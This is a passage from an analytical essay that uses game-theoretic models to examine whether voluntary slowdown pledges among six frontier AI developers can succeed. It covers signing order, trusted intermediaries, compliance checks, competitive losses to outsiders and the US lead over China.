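Developers might lie about their conditions, though. One that would sign if three others did could claim that it would sign only if all six did, hoping the others would go ahead without it. Another could promise to sign and then not sign. De Jaegher notes that stated intentions are not credible in theory, because a player gains from persuading others to act whatever it plans to do itself, but that they do lead to cooperation in stag hunt experiments. If the register automatically turned each entry into a binding signature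 once its condition was met, developers could no longer make empty promises, but they could still exaggerate how many others they need.

The order of signing also matters. Suppose the six developers answer one at a time, everyone hears each answer, and no answer can change. With four signers needed and α at 0.2, the last developer signs only if exactly three others have. Working backwards shows that the first two refuse and the other four sign, because each of the four knows that the pledge would fail without its signature. In theory, the pledge then always succeeds, whereas it fails about 9% of the time when developers decide simultaneously.

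In practice, developers would compete to refuse first, and the pledge would fail if one of the last four turned out to be unwilling. Refusals would also have to be final, because if a developer could refuse today and sign tomorrow, everyone could wait until the deadline, and the decisions would become simultaneous again.

With simultaneous signing, nobody has to go first, but developers still don't know who else will sign. By itself, this resembles the network in which nobody can observe anyone else, which had the lowest success rate in Choi and colleagues' experiment. A signing ceremony usually works because the host has already found out who will attend.

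A trusted intermediary could do this more systematically, and could keep the signers' names private if the pledge failed. It would need six links, one to each developer, while direct talks between every pair would need fifteen. If more than four developers made binding offers, it could choose four at random, which would settle who gets to stay out.

The intermediary would have to announce the result to everyone at once. If it wrote to each developer separately, each would know the result but might doubt that the others had received it. De Jaegher mentions a similar problem, the electronic mail game, in which players who communicate over an unreliable channel demand one confirmation after another.

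A public register of binding conditions or an intermediary that all developers trust would therefore remove most of the effect of partner structure on signing. Trust may be the harder requirement, because although the US government already deals with all six signers of the White House accord, Alibaba and DeepSeek would have little reason to tell it their conditions.

### Knowing that a rival complies

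A public register can make it common knowledge that OpenAI has signed, because signing is a single event that everyone can see. The other signers may still be unsure whether OpenAI has slowed down, because compliance lasts for months and happens mostly inside data centres.

Who partners with whom can matter again at this stage. A cloud company that rents computing power to a developer has some idea of how much the developer uses, so Google probably knows more about Anthropic's training than Meta does. If each signer can check only its own partners, the signers can be in the same position as the four developers in the square. A may see that B and D are complying but not know whether they have seen C comply. If A suspects that B doubts C, A has a reason to prepare for B to leave, even if all four are keeping their promises.

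A binding clause does not resolve doubt about whether other signers are complying, because the pledge is already in force and compliance is burdensome. This doubt can also return every month, whereas doubt about who will sign ends once they have signed. An inspector that reports on every signer to all of them at the same time would remove the doubt about compliance, but six auditors that each report only to their own client would not.

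## Why developers' payoffs do not follow a simple benefit rule

Even if signers could check on one another perfectly, each developer would still have to decide whether the pledge was worth signing. The argument's first premise makes this decision easy to work out, because under a step rule a developer's payoff depends only on whether it signs and how many others do.

A real developer's payoff depends on much more than a simple benefit rule includes, such as which companies sign, how far ahead the developer is and what companies outside the pledge do while it is in force. This is the main reason to doubt that the prediction about partner structure carries over to AI developers. Some of these complications only change the values in the threshold game, but others turn it into a different game, which may have no cooperation for partner structure to disrupt.

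### It matters which companies sign

Suppose six hypothetical developers hold 35%, 25%, 20%, 10%, 6% and 4% of the capability at the frontier. If the four smallest sign, the pledge covers 40% of the frontier, and if the four largest sign, it covers 90%. The three largest alone cover 80%, so three signatures can cover twice as much of the frontier as four.

If the pledge produces benefits only when it covers at least 70%, it needs the largest developer, because the other five hold only 65%. Under this threshold, if each of the others signs with probability 0.8, the largest developer is pivotal about 89% of the time and the smallest about 2% of the time. Under a four-of-six rule, each would be pivotal about 20% of the time. With α at 0.2, the largest developer has a strong reason to sign under the 70% threshold and the smallest has none, whereas all six have the same weak reason under the four-of-six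 rule.

Developers can write shares into a pledge, as the Montreal Protocol did with consumption. But the companies would still not be interchangeable, unlike the players in Mikkelsen and Bach's simulations, who differ only in their positions in the network.

### Risk may fall without a threshold

Suppose instead that each signature removes a sixth of the risk, adding about 0.17 to every developer's payoff. The signer gives up 0.2, so no developer gains by signing, however many others have signed. Yet each would be 0.8 better off if all six signed than if none did. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so partner structure can't make things worse, as in the linear games described earlier.

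Formal models of AI races differ in where they assume the danger comes from. None of the three below has a threshold number of signers.

- Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that every lab's research adds to the danger, so each lab that slows down can help a little.
- Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that the danger depends on how far the most capable firm has got ahead of safety research. A slowdown by any other firm does nothing directly.
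- Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, assume that only the winner's precautions matter.

A developer may also benefit from some restraint even if no other developer signs. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026. Under a strict step rule, a lone pause is a pure loss. OpenAI's pause makes more sense if a developer bears much of the harm that its own models cause. The pause is only modest evidence for this, since it was partial and OpenAI released a major new model, GPT-6 Astra, soon afterwards.

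### Losing ground to companies outside the pledge

A developer that slows down may lose customers, staff and its technical lead to those that don't. Suppose that each signer loses 0.5 for every developer that stays out, with r = 1 and c = 0.2 as before. If s of the six developers sign and the pledge succeeds, each signer gets

1 − 0.2 − 0.5 · (6 − s)

| Developers who sign | Payoff to each signer |
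|---|---|
| 4 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.8 |

A pledge that needs four signers fails. With exactly four, each signer gets a payoff of −0.2 and would do better to leave and get 0. A fifth developer could raise the four signers' payoffs to 0.3 by joining, but it would get 1 by staying out, so it has no reason to join.

If the pledge needs five signers, each of the five gets 0.3. Any signer that left would end the pledge and get nothing, so the pledge can hold. A lower threshold would be easier to reach if signers lost no ground, but because they do, it makes the pledge worthless to them.

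The binding clause also becomes more important. Without it, a lone signer would slow down while five rivals gained on it, and would lose 2.7. If developers decide independently, a five-of-six pledge without the clause is not worth signing, however likely each of the others is to sign. With the clause, the signing probability has a stable value of about 0.88, at which at least five developers sign about 85% of the time.

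This assumes that nobody else gains the ground signers lose. If the outsider gains it, it takes 0.5 from each of five signers and gets 3.5 in total, compared with 0.8 for joining. Five signers would still have no reason to leave, but every developer would much prefer to be the one outside. When they decide independently, the chance that at least five sign falls from 85% to about 2%. A unanimous pledge avoids this problem among the six developers because it leaves none of them outside.

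### A race that one careless team can win

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI succeeds with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster otherwise.

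A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety level S by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of an equally safe rival is worth e·S. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when

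S = μ / (e·n)

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they have more rivals or dislike them more. With μ = 2 and e = 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Six teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 67% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 71% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 72% |

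Information raises the danger here, although it mostly helped in the signing games, because these teams learn who is ahead rather than who is willing to cooperate. They also choose their safety levels once and cannot make them depend on anyone else's, so a team that finds a rival close behind can respond only by cutting its own precautions.

When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, with e = 1. The leader sets safety at 0.3 and wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If it pledged full safety instead, its score would be 0.5, and its rival could win with a safety level just below 0.7. This single pledge would more than halve the risk, to about 30%, which a step rule doesn't allow. But the leader's expected payoff would fall from 0.3 to zero.

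### How the level of risk changes the game

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between two developers that lasts up to W rounds. A safe developer pays a cost c in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, v. In each round, they divide a market benefit b in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a much larger prize, B, which they share if they tie. An unsafe developer loses everything with probability p. In each round there is also a probability q that people discover its carelessness and reject its product.

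The table gives a developer's average payoff per round.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | B/2W + b/2 − c | (1−q)·b/(v+1) + q·b − c |
| Developer is unsafe | (1−p)·[vB/W + (1−q)·vb/(v+1)] | (1−p)·[vB/2W + (1−q²)·b/2] |

A safe developer with an unsafe rival finishes second, so it gets none of B. For a short race, Han and colleagues used B = 10,000, W = 100, b = 4, c = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.5. These values give the following payoffs.

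| p | Both safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51 | 1.8 | 136 | 69 |
| 0.6 | 51 | 1.8 | 60 | 31 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 1.8 | 15 | 8 |

When p is 0.1, both developers do better if both cut corners. When p is 0.6, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. When p is 0.9, it is a stag hunt, in which each developer does best by matching its rival, whether the rival is safe or cuts corners.

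In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else, so the boundaries are simple. When p is above 1 − 1/v (0.33 here), both developers do better if both are safe, but imitation favours safety only when p is above 1 − 1/(3v) (0.78). Han and colleagues call the range between these values the dilemma zone and think regulation is needed only there. In a very long race, income earned during the race matters more than the prize, and safe behaviour mostly spreads without regulation.

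With more than two teams, the dilemma zone grows and the zone in which safety spreads by itself disappears, because one unsafe team can take the prize from all the others. If we ignore the small sums earned in each round, one unsafe team among N − 1 safe ones gains when p is below 1 − 1/(Nv). That limit rises from 0.67 for two teams to 0.89 for six.

The model represents a pledge imperfectly because its basic version has no public good, since a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it. Han and colleagues found that the short-race results also hold when the racers share the damage. The model is most useful for showing the size of the costs. Safety itself costs 1 per round, but a developer that stays safe while its rival cuts corners also gives up its 50 per round from the prize. A fixed c that covers only delay and testing would leave out nearly all of this loss.

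### The race on a network

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* models this race on networks of up to about 1,000 players with fixed partners. On square lattices, where everyone has four or eight partners, unsafe behaviour was almost as common as in a well-mixed population. Scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many partners and most players have few, made safe behaviour more common in most conditions, especially when the networks were highly clustered. The exceptions were mostly long races.

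But the benefit of hubs depends on the doubtful assumption that each player runs a separate race with every partner and adds up the payoffs, so a hub can win many prizes. When the researchers divided each player's total by its number of partners, the results were close to those for lattices, so the network hardly mattered. Dividing the payoffs seems more realistic, because Google can't win the AI race once against OpenAI and again against Anthropic.

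The researchers also forced some players to be safe at all times, starting with the best connected. In a long race with 1,000 players, forcing only the largest hub to be safe was usually enough to make everyone safe. This again shows that the number of signers is a poor guide to the outcome when players differ in influence, although the result may also depend on hubs collecting many prizes.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises to the two-player race without a network. Two developers can agree in advance to be safe, and the agreement stands only if both accept, much like a two-of-two pledge with a binding clause. If one breaks it, its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that openly declines to commit is not punished.

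In the dilemma zone, these agreements generally reduced unsafe behaviour more than punishing every careless developer did. When risk was low, developers could decline to commit and move fast, which was better for both. The agreements worked largely because the most successful players in much of the dilemma zone acted safely only with partners that had also committed, so a developer gained nothing by refusing. When punishment was inefficient, some players committed and then broke the agreement.

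Han and colleagues leave agreements among more than two developers to future work, and the extension looks difficult. In a pair, a developer can respond to a refusal by cutting corners on safety itself. If five of six developers are willing to pledge and one refuses, a willing developer can't cut corners only towards the one that refused, because it releases the same model to everyone. Responding to the refusal in this way would therefore end the whole pledge.

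### Models of pacing from 2026

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change their development speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds the safety level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The two main strategies are racing and pacing. Only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, only pacing is when the risk is high, and both are when the risk is in between.

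In one of their examples, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. The middle range, where a firm's choice to pace depends on what it expects its rival to do, then runs from a hazard of 0.5 to 1. The width of this range is the rate at which a rival's progress lowers a firm's profit, multiplied by the difference between the firms' top speed and the speed of safety research. The range is therefore wider when a firm can lose more to its rival.

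In an example from the middle range, a firm has a small lead over a rival that always races. The firm's payoff is 0.345 if it races too, and 0.340 if it slows until the rival catches up and then races. So it races, although both firms would do better if they both paced. This is close to a stag hunt, and in this kind of situation Anthropic's offer to slow down if others do could be sincere.

Pacing is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress until release, because it can build a lead before its rival reacts. In part of the middle range, pacing is an equilibrium only if the delay before release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour transparency about internal capabilities, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model, such information usually adds to the danger. The results differ because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can slow down or speed up in response to what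 they learn. Real developers can too, so theirs is the better model for judging whether to let in outside evaluators.

Gan models three labs racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. When the labs race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set their research at the level best for them jointly, the transition would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%. When only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every lab. The White House accord sets no limit on speed, so in this model it doesn't slow the race.

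The labs in Gan's model race because each wants the commercial prize and bears only part of the danger it creates. Bearing only part of the danger resembles free riding in the threshold game, but that game has no contest for a prize. The contest accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that racing labs would devote half their computing power to research. Even so, the figures suggest that the threshold game could omit around half of the problem.

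### What a slowdown costs each company

A slowdown doesn't hurt every company equally. The leader may lose least, because a general slowdown can preserve its position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for pacing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two competing states, argues that a frontrunner may pause from a position of strength, while a laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the follower keeps racing until it draws level. A pledge that slows everyone equally gives the follower no chance to catch up, so it may refuse to join.

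Funding also affects the cost of delay. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after the two companies' leaders called for a slowdown. A year's delay may be far more expensive for a developer that depends on investors' hopes for growth than for one that can pay for it from an established business.

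Unequal losses from signing can help a pledge because, unlike identical payoffs, they can settle who stays out. If four of the six developers would lose 0.1 by signing and the other two would lose 0.9, everyone can see which four should sign.

Shared ownership changes the payoffs less than one might expect. Suppose Google, which holds about 14% of Anthropic, stayed out of the five-of-six pledge and took 0.5 from each of the five signers, including Anthropic. It would gain 2.5 and lose only about 0.07 through its shares. The stake gives Google a second reason to dislike a slowdown, because it profits from Anthropic's growth.

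Developers may also sign to avoid having rules imposed on them. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make its voluntary accord binding. If a failed pledge would lead to a law that lowered each developer's payoff by 0.5, success would be worth 1.5 instead of 1. In the original four-of-six game, α would then fall from 0.2 to 0.13, and the tipping point from 0.37 to about 0.30.

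The threat of regulation has the opposite effect on a developer that wants regulation. A law would also bind its rivals, and complying with it would carry no antitrust risk, so such a developer might prefer the pledge to fail. Axios described AI leaders as urging governments to impose restraint across the field. It also quoted Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who accused tech companies of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits. So it is hard to know even whether the threat of regulation makes a particular developer more or less willing to sign.

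### The lead over China

The most important outsiders may be companies that no US pledge can include. Amodei wrote, in a passage Berkowitz quotes, that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" US companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's. If US companies slowed by more than that lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

On this view, how much a slowdown hurts the signers depends on how long it lasts. Suppose all six US developers sign, while two Chinese developers continue at full speed. Each signer gets 0.8 while the US lead lasts. Once both Chinese developers have caught up, each of them lowers every signer's payoff by 0.5. The payoff then falls to −0.2 even though all six are still keeping the pledge, and no choice of k among the six can prevent this.

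Opponents of a slowdown think even a short one would do too much harm. Axios quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the US can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Leavy (2026) took a similar view in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Taken literally, Bessent's claim means that no safety benefit could make up for losing the lead. The two-state model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allows for the opposite case, in which the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence would outweigh the benefit of winning, so a pause can serve a state's own interest.

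These statements don't measure anyone's payoffs, and the people who made them have commercial or political interests. But Amodei and Bessent, who disagree about pacing, both think its cost depends heavily on what outsiders do. This is evidence against a fixed cost c, whichever of them is right about how much room there is to slow down.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses a model of two countries to estimate how long a lead might last. In the model, a follower six months behind takes about 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because at first it gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes. A follower with as much computing power as the leader takes only 4.4 months.

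Even a mutual pause becomes harder to maintain over time. Computing power keeps growing, so a country that secretly resumes development can catch up with the paused leader sooner. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 after two years, which leaves the leader less time to respond. A voluntary agreement is workable for about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much, but it is never workable if monitoring costs twice as much. These figures depend on assumed inputs, but a pledge could plausibly stop being worthwhile in this way even if its text and signers stayed the same.

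US developers can try to protect their lead, but this may make a wider agreement less likely. Amodei's essay also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips to China, and Stan (2026) reports Beijing's hostile reply in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Export limits could reduce what US signers lose to Chinese developers, but could also give those developers another reason not to sign.

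### When a step is close enough

A defender of the argument can reply that a step, though simplified, may still be a good approximation. We can check this with Peña and colleagues' rule, because it depends only on whether a developer gains or loses by signing at each number of other signers. These are the gains from signing for six developers without a binding clause, with r = 1 and c = 0.2.

| Benefit rule | 0 others sign | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
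|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step at four | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| S-shaped curve | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.30 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Equal benefit from each signer | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Step at four, 0.5 lost per outsider | −2.7 | −2.2 | −1.7 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Step at five, 0.5 lost per outsider | −2.7 | −2.2 | −1.7 | −1.2 | +0.3 | −0.2 |

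In the S-shaped example, the total benefit rises to 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.80, 0.95 and 1 as more developers sign. The plus and minus signs match those for the step, and the game still has a tipping point and a mixed state. The step approximation therefore gets the kind of outcome right, but it overstates how high the cost can be before the pledge fails, because the critical ratio is about 0.26 for the S-shaped benefit and 0.35 for the step.

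When each signer adds the same benefit, or when signers of a four-of-six pledge lose 0.5 for each outsider, a developer never gains by signing. Without a binding clause, these pledges fail even in a well-mixed field, so partner structure cannot make the outcome worse. Under the five-of-six pledge, signing benefits a developer at one number of other signers, but the losses when few others sign are so large that developers who decide independently still won't sign without a binding clause.

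A step therefore works best for a measure that puts signers at little competitive disadvantage and becomes much more valuable once most developers adopt it. A shared testing standard might qualify if customers and insurers began to demand it after the fourth large developer adopted it. The developers would also need to be similarly important, or the pledge would need to name the ones that must sign. A binding clause makes the signers' duties begin at k, but it doesn't by itself create a step in the benefit, because the risk may still fall gradually.

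A pledge to admit outside evaluators comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, because it need not delay a release. A pledge to slow development doesn't come as close, because its value depends on which developers stay out and how long the slowdown lasts. A step rule describes a slowdown pledge best when the pledge needs every developer near the frontier to join and ends before any other developer can catch up.
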